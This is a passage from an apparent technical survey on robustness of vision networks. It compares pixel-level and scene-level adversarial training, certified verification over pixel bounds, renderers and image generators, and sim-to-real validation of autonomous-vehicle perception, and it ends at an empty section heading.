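Rotating a picture does not break a correlation between an object and its background, so these tests cannot reveal whether pixel-level training changes reliance on spurious features. Moayeri and colleagues tested that with 20 public networks. The networks are ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks, with five bounds for each norm. Moayeri and colleagues compared each one with an ordinary network of the same architecture, using three measures:

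- **Background gap.** ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes and pastes objects onto new backgrounds. In one version the background comes from another picture of the same class, and in the other from a picture of a random class. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Both contain pasted objects, so the pasting itself should not affect the gap much.
- **Waterbirds gap.** In this set of composite pictures, 95% of the training examples show land birds on land or waterbirds on water. The gap is the difference in test accuracy between those pairings and the reversed ones. Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new final layer for this task, so the features came from the original training.
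- **Noise sensitivity.** They added noise to the object or to its surroundings and compared the losses in accuracy. A network that relies on the object should lose more when the noise covers the object.

| Measure | ℓ2-trained networks | ℓ∞-trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Larger background gap than the ordinary network | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Larger Waterbirds gap than the ordinary network | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
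| Less sensitive to the object, 10 broad classes | Yes | Yes |
| Less sensitive to the object, 1,000 classes | Yes | No |

An ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own class, while one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 bound of 5 lost 18.9%.

The difference between the norms fits the theory for linear models, which predicted that training against ℓ2 attacks would increase reliance on spurious features, and that training against ℓ∞ attacks would do so only when the spurious feature is larger than the core one. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the same condition also explains the last two rows of the table. Ten broad classes have very different backgrounds, so an attacker needs a large perturbation to make one background resemble another, while a smaller one is enough with 1,000 classes. Their theory does not explain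 why ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds in some wider networks.

Lower accuracy alone can't account for the ℓ2 result, although adversarial training may make networks more dependent on context by making them worse at recognising objects. The ResNet-50 with the 18.9% loss had an ordinary ImageNet accuracy of 56.1%, down from 75.8%. But the ℓ∞-trained networks lost about as much ordinary accuracy as the ℓ2-trained ones, and only half of them had a larger background gap.

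Their evidence from ObjectNet is weaker. Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on shifted pictures by its accuracy on ImageNet. Adversarial training left this ratio roughly constant for blurred and noisy pictures, which keep the usual backgrounds, but lowered it for ObjectNet, which breaks the usual correlations. They concluded that reliance on spurious features caused the drop. However, the ratio corrects fairly for differences in ImageNet accuracy only if less accurate ordinary networks keep the same share of their accuracy on ObjectNet as more accurate ones do. Taori and colleagues compared models of equal ImageNet accuracy and found that attack-resistant ones did only slightly worse on ObjectNet, if at all. ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, so backgrounds may not have caused the drop.

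Moayeri and colleagues showed that a spurious feature can improve a network's score on a pixel-attack test. They tinted most CIFAR-10 pictures from five classes red and most from the other five green, by raising one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about eight times the common ℓ∞ bound, so a perturbation within that bound cannot remove the tint. They trained ordinary networks on sets that varied in how often the tint matched the class, then attacked each network on test pictures with the same correlation as its training set. Networks trained with a stronger correlation were more accurate, and their advantage was up to four times larger under attack than without an attack. A developer who looked only at accuracy under attack would choose the network that relied most on the tint.

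This increased reliance on backgrounds doesn't contradict Hesse and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and less on texture. Shapes and backgrounds both cover many pixels, and a small perturbation can't erase either. Kang and colleagues' preference for ℓ2 training looks less attractive, though, because ℓ2 training transferred better to other attacks but also caused the larger increase in reliance on backgrounds.

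### Training on rendered failures

In scene-level training, the network trains on rendered scenes that it previously got wrong. Jain and colleagues did this with VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on 12 classes of rendered objects, such as cars, buses and helmets. It labelled 98.6% of the unaltered pictures correctly. Changing the viewpoint and slightly altering the object's shape lowered this to between 48.5% and 65.7%, depending on which of three gradient searches they used. Thirty paid participants in an online survey each labelled 15 of the altered pictures and were right 98% of the time.

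Jain and colleagues then replaced half of the training pictures with semantic counterexamples and trained the network further. On counterexamples computed for the original network, accuracy rose from 48.5% to as much as 95.0%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed at about 98%. New searches against the retrained network are a harder test because they target its remaining weaknesses. On a smaller set of 232 pictures, the most damaging search had lowered the original network's accuracy to 48.3%. The same search lowered the retrained networks' accuracy to between 79.7% and 87.9%, so retraining removed most but not all of the failures.

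The results were less consistent for two other networks. The table shows accuracy under new searches against ResNet-50. The baselines come from the full test set. Jain and colleagues print an "original network" row beside the retrained results, but it is identical to the one for VGG-16, probably by mistake.

| ResNet-50 retrained on counterexamples from | Tested with FGSM search | Tested with gradient descent | Tested with Carlini-Wagner search |
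|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 46.8% | 61.2% | 69.7% |
| FGSM search | 50.0% | 33.1% | 69.8% |
| Gradient descent | 77.1% | 56.9% | 86.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner search | 73.3% | 58.6% | 71.1% |

None of the retrained versions did better against gradient descent, and one did much worse. Part of the reason may be that the gradient-descent search could change the viewpoint by up to 3 radians (about 170 degrees) for ResNet-50 but only 1 radian for VGG-16. Jain and colleagues also computed the counterexamples once, for the original network, whereas adversarial training recomputes them as the network changes.

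The mean average precision of their car detector, SqueezeDet, rose from 65.9 to 72.8 on counterexamples but fell from 99.4 to 84.7 on unaltered scenes.

### Are counterexamples better than random scenes?

Some of these gains might come from seeing more viewpoints, without a search for failures. Jain and colleagues compared their searches with two ways of sampling five rotations per object. Ordinary random sampling lowered VGG-16's accuracy to 58.2%. Halton sampling, which spreads its samples more evenly over the range, lowered it to 27.4%, while the best gradient search lowered it to 48.5%. Halton sampling also scored higher on "information worth", which combines how much the pictures confuse the network with how closely they resemble the originals.

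Jain and colleagues preferred the gradient searches because sampling needs five pictures to produce one useful example. But their gradient searches also took five steps, and each step renders a picture and computes a gradient, so it's doubtful that they save computation. More importantly, Jain and colleagues did not retrain a network on the random or Halton samples, so their results can't establish that semantic counterexamples make better training data than random scenes.

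Engstrom and colleagues compared ways of training ImageNet networks on rotated and shifted pictures. One network trained on a random rotation and shift of each picture. Another trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, which made training about six times slower.

| Training on ImageNet | Unaltered pictures | One random change | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
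| Random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Training on hard examples helped even when the test used random changes. Taking a vote among the network's predictions for several slightly altered copies of each picture raised the worst-case score further, to 56%. The gain from hard examples was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the worst-case score was already 58.9% with random training and rose to 69.2% with worst-of-ten training.

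In the TaxiNet study, by contrast, extra training images from a learned distribution of failures helped less than random ones. This may be because the TaxiNet search concentrated on one stretch of runway, while worst-of-ten training draws new candidates from the whole range every time and picks the hardest for the current network. Nobody has tested this explanation on rendered scenes.

### From known objects to new ones

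A network trained on many poses of one object may still misclassify other objects of the same class. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on the original ImageNet photographs plus misclassified poses of their 30 rendered objects, and tested it on random poses. For the 30 objects, the median error rate fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. For seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. Confident errors on the new objects fell somewhat more, from 48.2% to 33.3%.

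The training set had one object for each class, so the network could learn to recognise a particular school bus from any side by its colours and markings, without learning what school buses have in common. Madan and colleagues' training set had 40 objects per category, and accuracy fell by at most eight points on new objects. The comparison is loose because their categories were fewer and easier to tell apart, but it suggests that the poor transfer came from too few objects and is not a general limit of scene-level training.

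### Learned weather and viewpoints

A developer who wants to train against snow needs a renderer for snow, or something that can stand in for one. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, use a "model of natural variation". This is a function G that takes a picture x and a setting n, such as an amount of snow, and returns the same picture under that condition. The developer can write G by hand or train it on examples of both conditions. Training then minimises

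average over pictures of [ max over n of loss(F(G(x, n)), correct answer) ]

This has the same form as pixel-level adversarial training, with G(x, n) in place of x + δ. The search for the worst n covers only changes G can produce, but these can be far larger than any pixel bound allows.

The comparison is relevant to the third claim because it also included networks trained against norm-bounded attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, which reprints the work, reports tests on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs with changes in lighting, background colour, haze, snow and contrast. Networks trained with G did significantly better than both ordinary and pixel-trained networks. This advantage is unsurprising where the test used the same kind of change as the training, but it shows that a network could have learned to handle these conditions and that pixel-level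 training did not teach it to. However, the images were simple, and a learned G may omit important effects of real weather or add artifacts of its own.

*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) applies the same idea to viewpoints. The method first fits a neural radiance field (NeRF) to photographs or renderings of an object from several sides. A NeRF is a function that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To compute one pixel of a new view, the program follows a line from the camera through the scene and adds up the colours along it, giving more weight to dense points that nothing in front hides. Training alternates between searching for viewpoints that raise the classifier's loss and updating the classifier on images rendered from those viewpoints. Fitting and rendering a NeRF is slow, so the method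 uses a faster version called Instant-NGP.

This method can show the other side of an object, which rotating a finished photograph cannot do. It still needs several pictures of every training object, so the same question about new objects applies to it as to Alcorn and colleagues' experiment.

### The missing tests

The table sets out which combinations of training and testing these experiments cover. Gains and losses are relative to ordinary training.

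| Trained on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel attacks | Rotated and shifted pictures | Gain of about 3 points in two CIFAR-10 studies, loss of 10 in another (Rowe and colleagues); loss of 25 on MNIST |
| Pixel attacks | Swapped backgrounds | Mostly a loss with ℓ2, mixed with ℓ∞ (Moayeri and colleagues) |
| Pixel attacks | Haze, snow, lighting | Worse than training on those changes (Robey and colleagues) |
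| Pixel attacks | Rendered poses | **No matched test in these studies** |
| Rotations and shifts | Pixel attacks | No gain on CIFAR-10 |
| Strong elastic warps | Pixel attacks | Loss (Kang and colleagues) |
| Rendered scenes | New searches, same classes | Gain of 31 to 40 points for VGG-16 on the hardest search, mixed for ResNet-50 (Jain and colleagues) |
| Rendered poses | New objects, same classes | Gain of about 11 points (Alcorn and colleagues) |
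| Rendered scenes or poses | Pixel attacks | **Not reported by Jain or Alcorn and colleagues** |

The filled rows support the third claim. Pixel-level training did not greatly improve performance on any change outside the bound used in training, and networks trained on those changes usually did much better.

The last row bears on whether developers could replace pixel-level training with scene-level training. They probably could not, because a search over ten scene parameters trains the network along a few directions in the space of images, and a pixel attacker can use all the others. The curve-classification experiment of Kindermans and Staats comes closest to testing this. Their network, trained on rendered pictures, largely withstood a search over curves but not a pixel attack. Adding random pixel noise to the training fixed most of the problem. Whether this would also work for photographs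 of streets is unknown.

These experiments mostly use older convolutional networks on small images or single objects. More recent studies cover parts of the design. Jia and colleagues tested versions of CLIP hardened against pixel attacks, and *LIBERO-Plus* retrained a robot policy on varied scenes, but neither study trained matched copies of a model on both kinds of change. A tester could fill part of this gap without training anything, by running the 20 public networks that Moayeri and colleagues tested, along with their ordinary counterparts, on rendered objects in many poses.

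## Proofs over pixel sets and over scene parameters

The experiments described so far can reveal failures but can't show that none remain, because they test only a finite number of inputs. A certificate is a proof that a network's output is correct, or stays the same, for every input in a stated set. Researchers first developed certificates for pixel-level perturbations and later adapted the same methods to changes in colour, camera position and light.

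### Two ways to prove a pixel bound

Suppose a network labels an image x "car". A pixel-level certificate for the bound ε proves that

score for "car" − highest other score > 0, for every x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

No attack within the bound can then change the label, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Bound propagation can produce such a proof by computing, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit in the network can take. Suppose one pixel value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and two units in the first layer both double it. Each unit then lies between 0.8 and 1.2. If a later unit subtracts one from the other, the true result is always zero, but subtracting the two ranges gives anything from −0.4 to 0.4, because the ranges don't record that both units depend on the same pixel. A proof can therefore fail even when no attack exists. Verifiers such as CROWN lose less information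 because they bound each unit by two linear functions of the input instead of two numbers. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the set into smaller parts and prove each part separately.

The other way, randomised smoothing, treats the network as a black box. The developer adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the label that the network assigns most often. Suppose the noise in each pixel value has a standard deviation σ of 0.5, and the network labels 90% of the copies "car". If an attacker moves the image by an ℓ2 distance d, that share can fall by at most erf(d / (2√2 σ)), where erf is the error function. For d = 0.52 the fall is just under 40 percentage points, so "car" is still the majority label. This certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies, and it holds only with high statistical confidence because the 90% is an estimate.

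Smoothing works for networks of any size. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends it to models that generate answers by grouping answers with the same meaning. The guarantee then also depends on an upper bound on the grouping program's error rate.

Neither method needs a model of the scene, since both start from an actual image. But the set is so small that even moving a sharp edge by one pixel exceeds the common bounds.

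### Turning an angle into the network's input

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, found a simple way to reuse pixel-level verifiers. Their tool, Semantify-NN, adds layers in front of the network that compute the altered picture from a parameter such as hue or angle. To brighten a pixel value v by an amount b without leaving the range from 0 to 1, for example, the added layer computes

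ReLU(v + b) − ReLU(v + b − 1)

ReLU is a standard network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. With v = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the result is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. Because the picture is fixed, b is the only input, so the verifier has to bound one number instead of thousands.

The improvement is large for hue, which covers 360 degrees. For a CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 2,048 units, converting a hue shift into an ordinary pixel bound certified shifts of only 0.2 degrees on average. The added layers raised this average to 21 degrees, and splitting the range into parts raised it to 58. A grid search found failures at 87 degrees on average, so the region between 58 and 87 degrees remained undecided.

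Rotation is harder. Consider a white dot on a black picture, ten pixels from the centre. Turning the picture by 0 to 90 degrees can put the dot anywhere on an arc about 16 pixels long. Every pixel on the arc is black at some angles and white at others, so its range is 0 to 1. A verifier that has only these ranges must allow for a picture with the whole arc white and one with no dot, though no rotation produces either. If the picture turns by half a degree, the dot moves 0.09 pixels and the pixel values change by about a tenth. The verifier can then split the full range of angles into 180 such intervals and prove each one separately.

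Verification over wide ranges also fails for a second reason. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that when one pass of such a verifier succeeds for a set of pictures, the result also holds for every blend of them. Blending an upright 1 with a 1 on its side gives a plus sign. If some blend belongs to another class, a single pass can succeed only if the network misclassifies that blend.

They divided each half-degree interval into 100 parts, computed the ranges for each part, then merged the ranges so that each interval needed only one set of linear bounds. The table shows average results for 200 test images.

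| Network | Certified without splitting | Certified with splitting | Failure found by grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.6° | 46.2° | 51.4° |
| Same network, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 1.4° | 45.5° | 46.0° |
| Traffic signs, 4 layers of 256 units | 0.04° | 31.5° | 33.4° |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 units | 0.006° | 14.8° | 37.5° |

The second row gives some evidence on whether pixel-level robustness carries over to other changes. Adversarial training more than doubled the rotation angle that the verifier could prove without splitting, but the adversarially trained network failed at a smaller rotation than the ordinarily trained one. The training made the network easier to verify but not more robust to rotation. This comparison covers only one pair of networks on handwritten digits.

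The guarantee is exact for the formula in the added layers, but that formula rotates a finished image rather than the object itself, as do Engstrom and colleagues' rotations.

### Putting a renderer inside the proof

To prove something about a scene, a verifier needs the renderer R as well as the network F. Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues (2020), in *CAMUS*, wrote the goal as

for every θ: F(R(θ)) satisfies the requirement for θ

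The scene parameters θ record where the pedestrians are, which gives the verifier the correct answer for each image. The demonstration used black-and-white pictures of up to 7 by 7 pixels, in which white pixels stood for obstacles. The network had to raise an alarm if any obstacle lay in the bottom half. One logic solver proved that the network, although trained on only 500 pictures, never missed an obstacle there. The proof took 0.04 seconds for 3-by-3 pictures and 434 seconds for 7-by-7 ones. Three other solvers failed to finish the largest case within an hour.

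*Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes such proofs feasible for photorealistic scenes. It represents a scene as a neural radiance field or as up to a million coloured, semi-transparent blobs called Gaussians. The program computes bounds on every pixel for a continuous range of camera positions, then passes them to CROWN. The difficult steps are ones that ordinary networks lack, such as sorting the blobs by distance to determine which ones hide others. Bounding each place in the sorted list separately would allow one blob to occupy two places at once. The method therefore compares each pair of blobs instead of sorting them, which gives the same picture but tighter bounds.

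The method was applied to a ResNet classifier, a YOLO object detector and GateNet, a network that estimates position. For example, as a camera circled an aeroplane through 360 degrees, the method identified the viewing angles for which the ResNet provably gave the right label. The guarantee assumes that the blobs or the radiance field reproduces the real object correctly from every angle in the range.

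Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, avoid analysing a renderer. They render the same view twice in CARLA, once in clear weather and once in fog, at night or in low sun, and consider every blend of the two:

x(s) = clear + s · (degraded − clear), with s between 0 and 1

The blend has only one parameter, s, unlike a pixel bound wide enough to include the night picture. They applied it to four steering networks with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units, at 133 camera positions on one of their two roads. They calculated from the lane width and speed that the car could tolerate a sustained steering error of about 0.84 degrees. The bounds showed conditions in which the networks trained only in clear weather failed, and gave preliminary evidence that the worst error can occur at an intermediate strength that no test drive had covered.

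The guarantee depends on the blend realistically depicting half-strength fog or a half-lowered sun. This is plausible for thin, even haze but less so for the sun, because real shadows move as it sinks, while a blend fades one set of shadows out and another in.

Ghalan and colleagues also found that a realistic appearance isn't enough. A standard fog formula matched CARLA's rendered fog fairly well, with an R² of 0.85 on the road area, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the rendered fog, so they abandoned the formula.

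### Learned image generators

If no simple renderer exists, a second network can learn to produce the images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) did this for the small taxiing network that Julian and colleagues had attacked. It used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that another network can't distinguish from the training images. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading, and two extra numbers that account for other variation, such as whether a centreline dash is in view. Joining the generator to the taxiing network gives one network with four inputs.

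This was feasible only after heavy simplification. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) explains that the original colour camera images were 200 by 360 pixels, or 216,000 values, compared with 128 in the taxiing network's grey grid. Katz and colleagues also replaced their first generator with a simpler one with four hidden layers of 256 units.

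They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. The proof guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway from any sideways position on it, provided its heading error is reasonably small. The only cells on the runway that the proof did not settle were those near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. If the aircraft starts on the runway pointing within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds.

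These results hold only for pictures that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues checked its coverage by finding the closest picture it could produce to each training picture. The same check showed that an alternative generator produced only views between the dashes, so a proof using it would have left the dashes out. But the training pictures came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and the study left other weather and times of day to future work. The proof therefore doesn't cover conditions like the dim mornings and the runway intersection where the larger TaxiNet network failed in simulation.

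### The largest closed-loop proof

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) appear to have produced the largest closed-loop result of 2025 or 2026, in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. A simulated car must brake for a stationary obstacle, starting up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. They divided these starting states into 10,000 cells. For each cell, they searched for a crash and, if they found none, tried to prove that the car always stops in time.

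| Image generator | Verified by | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey pictures | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey pictures | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour pictures | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the crashes have little to do with perception. At full braking the car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so from 20 metres per second it needs about 25 metres to stop. The same calculation over the whole grid shows that a crash is unavoidable from nearly a third of the starting states, even with perfect vision.

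The second row is complete, but it covers very little variation. The GAN's four extra inputs range only from −0.01 to 0.01 and have no physical meaning. The last row is more informative because its "world model", a generator with 28,591 parameters, takes the height of the sun as its one extra input. That height ranges from 0 to 90 degrees, and a cell proved safe is safe at every height in the range. Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells.

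The perception network in that row has 98,000 parameters and takes 32-by-32-pixel images. It replaced the benchmark's original network, which uses attention, an operation that verifiers bound poorly. In ten GPU-hours, the method proved 120 cells for the replacement but only 10 for an attention network of the original size, with 1.73 million parameters. The larger network had an average distance error of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for the replacement. A developer who needs a proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate network.

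### Accuracy under a bounded shift

The certificates so far each cover one picture or one starting state. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) instead bounds a network's accuracy over a whole collection of pictures. It measures the shift in the collection by Wasserstein distance, which here is an average colour change. The network receives each picture after one random colour change with standard deviation σ. If the shift has size d, accuracy falls by at most erf(d / (2√2 σ)), the same expression as for pixel noise.

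Suppose accuracy with random colour changes is 85% and σ is 1. A shift of size 0.5, such as multiplying every picture's red values by about 1.4 and then rescaling, can lower accuracy by at most 20 points, to 65%. The bound depends on the average shift, so it also holds if half the pictures shift by twice as much and the rest not at all.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. When they kept only one randomly chosen colour channel of each picture, the certified accuracy was 87.1% for a colour shift of any size. Their colour shift multiplies a whole channel by one factor, and rescaling the single remaining channel removes that factor, so the shift doesn't change the network's input.

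The guarantee requires a known family of changes in which applying two changes in a row is equivalent to applying a single change from the same family. If no change in the family turns one picture into the other, the distance between them is infinite and the bound is useless. Kumar and colleagues say their distances may not suit changes in weather. A developer must also know how large the real shift will be.

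### Changes described in words

In June 2026, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, removed the image generator altogether. Their method applies to CLIP, which converts pictures and phrases into vectors of length one and gives a picture the label whose vector is closest. Two prompts, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane. The method rotates the part z of the picture's vector that lies in this plane and leaves the rest unchanged. For any two labels, the difference between their scores at angle φ is then

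A cos φ + B sin φ + C

Setting this to zero gives the exact angles at which the label can change. For one picture of gyoza, the label stayed the same for the first 77% of the way to "triangular" and then changed to "samosa".

The calculation doesn't bound CLIP's image network, so it works however large that network is. But the guarantee covers a path through vectors, so it applies to pictures of a more triangular gyoza only if those pictures produce vectors on that path. To test this assumption, Yang and colleagues compared the share of the path on which the label held with the share along a path fitted to sequences of pictures. With prompts alone, the average difference was at most 9.6 percentage points for generated sequences, but it reached 26.8 points for real aircraft seen from different viewpoints. Several differences were zero, but these only weakly support the assumption because they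 can occur when the label never changes along the fitted path. The researchers also used CLIP to order the real pictures, so that test isn't independent of the model.

They can allow for vectors that lie off the path by a set distance, and then certify only the angles where the label stays the same. They did not estimate how large that distance is for real pictures.

### Exact sets and true models

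Julian and colleagues used small pixel changes to make their taxiing network steer an aircraft off the runway. Katz and colleagues later proved that the same network keeps the aircraft on the runway from a wide range of starting states. Both results are correct because the generator cannot produce the perturbed images. A scene-level proof therefore gives no protection against an attacker who can alter the camera feed.

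A pixel-level certificate can start from a real camera picture, so nobody has to trust an image model. But it covers only that picture and its close neighbours, so a developer can certify thousands of daytime pictures without learning anything about dusk. Scene-level proofs can cover dusk, but only as the image model depicts it.

The natural remedy is to combine them by proving that the system is safe for every picture within some pixel distance of a generated one. Katz and colleagues proposed combining scene variation with noise as future work. This is difficult because the distance would have to be at least as large as the image model's error. Akinwande and colleagues' colour world model has a typical error of 0.118 per pixel value on new CARLA pictures, nearly four times the common ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. Over a whole picture, that is an ℓ2 distance of about 6.5, compared with 0.52 in the smoothing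 example above. These errors are measured against simulated pictures, and a real camera would probably add more.

Another approach is to restrict the scene until the image model is nearly exact. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) certifies the error of a camera-position estimate from the known geometry of a target, and in its basic form assumes that nothing else is in view. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) also computes certified position estimates from bounds on the image of a known target, including in a plane-landing scenario. Such assumptions might hold for runway markings, but they do not hold for a street with pedestrians, parked cars and changing weather.

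## Physical tests and incidents on the road

A failure found in simulation may come from inaccuracies in the simulator. Rendered metal can look wrong and simulated tyres can grip too well, and either can cause a failure in a system that has no weakness that matters on a real road. The reality gap is the difference between a model's behaviour on simulated images and on real ones. Researchers measure it by recreating simulated failures with real objects and vehicles.

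### Rebuilding rendered scenes

Leclerc and colleagues checked whether the failures they found with 3DB also occur in photographs. They used 3D models of a real studio room and of real objects, some of which came from an existing collection and some of which they bought and scanned. For each object, they chose five renderings that a ResNet-18 labelled correctly and five that it mislabelled. They then put the real object in the same place in the room and photographed it, using a phone app to match the rendered view. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both.

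Agreement was lower for metal objects, such as the hammer and the drill, than for the bowl, the mug and the sandal. Scanning does not capture how shiny a surface is and tends to record reflections as part of the object's colour, so Leclerc and colleagues had adjusted the scanned surfaces by hand. They suspected that reproducing the surfaces more precisely would raise the agreement.

*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, July 2026) reported a slightly higher figure. The researchers tested models that look at the inside of a car and answer questions such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. They used a search program to vary rendered scenes and find ones that the models answered wrongly. They then rebuilt 53 of the scenes in a real car, with three people taking turns as the driver and a doll as the baby, and gave both versions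 of each scene to a BMW prototype. For 89% of the answers, the prototype was right in both versions or wrong in both.

The 85% is nevertheless better evidence that simulated failures are real. Half of Leclerc and colleagues' renderings were failures, so if the network's errors on photographs were unrelated to its errors on renderings, the two would agree only 50% of the time. The car study compared 12 answers per scene, most of which the prototype probably got right. If it answered 94% of the questions correctly in each version and the errors were unrelated, the agreement would still be 0.94² + 0.06², or about 89%. The real error rates may have been different, but agreement can be high almost entirely because the questions are easy.

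Counting by answer also gives a higher figure than counting by scene, because a single disagreement among the 12 answers makes a scene differ. The disagreements were concentrated in a few features, such as luggage partly hidden behind the front seats and a black belt over a black shirt. They occurred in only 2% of cases for features such as the driver's gender and emotion. When Sorokin and Friedl restyled the renderings to look more like real photographs, agreement rose by 2.6%.

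### A pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, recreated whole drives in a detailed simulation of a California test track. They used Scenic, the scene-description language from the TaxiNet study, to describe a car turning right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping and how long the hesitation lasted. A run was unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which is only 0.4 metres beyond the front bumper.

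Only 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues repeated seven of the cases several times each on the track, with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. Two of the seven were unsafe in simulation, three were safe but close to unsafe cases, and two were clearly safe.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 runs | 3 runs |
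| Safe in simulation | 1 run | 14 runs |

62.5% of the runs of unsafe cases were unsafe in reality, and 93.3% of the runs of safe cases were safe. The five unsafe runs included one collision with the dummy.

Two standard measures summarise such a table. Precision is the share of simulated failures that also happen in reality, here 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. Recall is the share of real failures that the simulation predicted, here 5 out of 6, or 83%. With low precision, engineers spend time on failures that don't happen in reality. Low recall is more dangerous, because the real vehicle fails in cases that it passed in simulation.

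Recall is also harder to estimate, because it depends on how many apparently safe cases the testers try. About a third of the track runs used cases that were unsafe in simulation, but only 2% of all simulated cases were unsafe. Suppose the testers had drawn 1,000 simulated cases at random. About 20 would be unsafe in simulation, and at 62.5% precision, 12 or 13 of those would also be unsafe on the track. If 1% of the other 980 were unsafe on the track too, that would add about 10 real failures, and recall would fall to roughly 56%. Running 1,000 track tests would be impractical, because setup took about eight people half a day and 25 runs took another half day.

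Repeating the same case could give very different results. In one safe case, the closest distance between car and pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. In another, the simulated distance was 5.85 metres, but the car came within 1.94 metres in one of the three real runs. Part of this variation came from the equipment, since a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Part also came from the driving software. When Fremont and colleagues ran the same simulation five times, the car's path differed each time.

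They also replayed the recordings of the six unsafe runs to look for causes. They attributed four to planning, mostly because the car kept switching between giving way and overtaking, and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk. In the only perception failure, the software missed the pedestrian for at least a second, and that run ended in the collision. The software detected obstacles with a laser scanner, so these results provide little evidence about networks that use camera images.

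### Searching recorded drives

Developers who have a large collection of labelled road images can search it for scenes that match a simulated failure instead of staging the failure physically. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that converts a scene description written in Scenic, such as "a car 4 to 10 metres ahead and not in a junction", into logical conditions. A solver then checks whether the positions, headings and object types recorded for a real image could satisfy them. Extra objects in the image don't prevent a match. The developers run their perception model on the matching images to see whether it fails there too.

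Kim and colleagues tried five descriptions on 700 images from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, and asked three people to do the same search by eye. The program found every image on which all three people agreed, plus some they had missed. For pedestrians in a junction, the program returned 58 images and the people found 42. Eight of the 16 extra images were wrong, because the labels placed a pedestrian in the junction who was actually on the pavement.

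The study tested only the search, not whether any simulated failure recurred. The method also depends on the labels, which in this test gave each object's type, position and heading but not the weather, the light or the colour of a car. They could not be used to look for a failure caused by low sun or an orange vehicle. A rare scene may also be missing from the collection. Neither the program nor the people found a car cutting in from the right.

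In *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021) made the matching pairs artificially. They took 500 real street images in which people had labeled every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on, and used a generative model to create a new image from each set of labels. The two images in a pair therefore have the same layout and differ only in appearance. A network then labeled the pixels of both. Its score for a class was the area where its labels and the correct ones overlapped, divided by the area that either covered.

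Scores on the real and painted images correlated at 0.7 for both cars and pedestrians. An image that is hard in one version therefore tends to be hard in the other, perhaps partly because small or hidden objects are difficult in both. But this correlation accounts for only about half of the variation in scores (0.7² = 0.49). A second program could also identify from the network's output whether the input was real or painted, so the errors differed in detail.

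### Printing a perturbation

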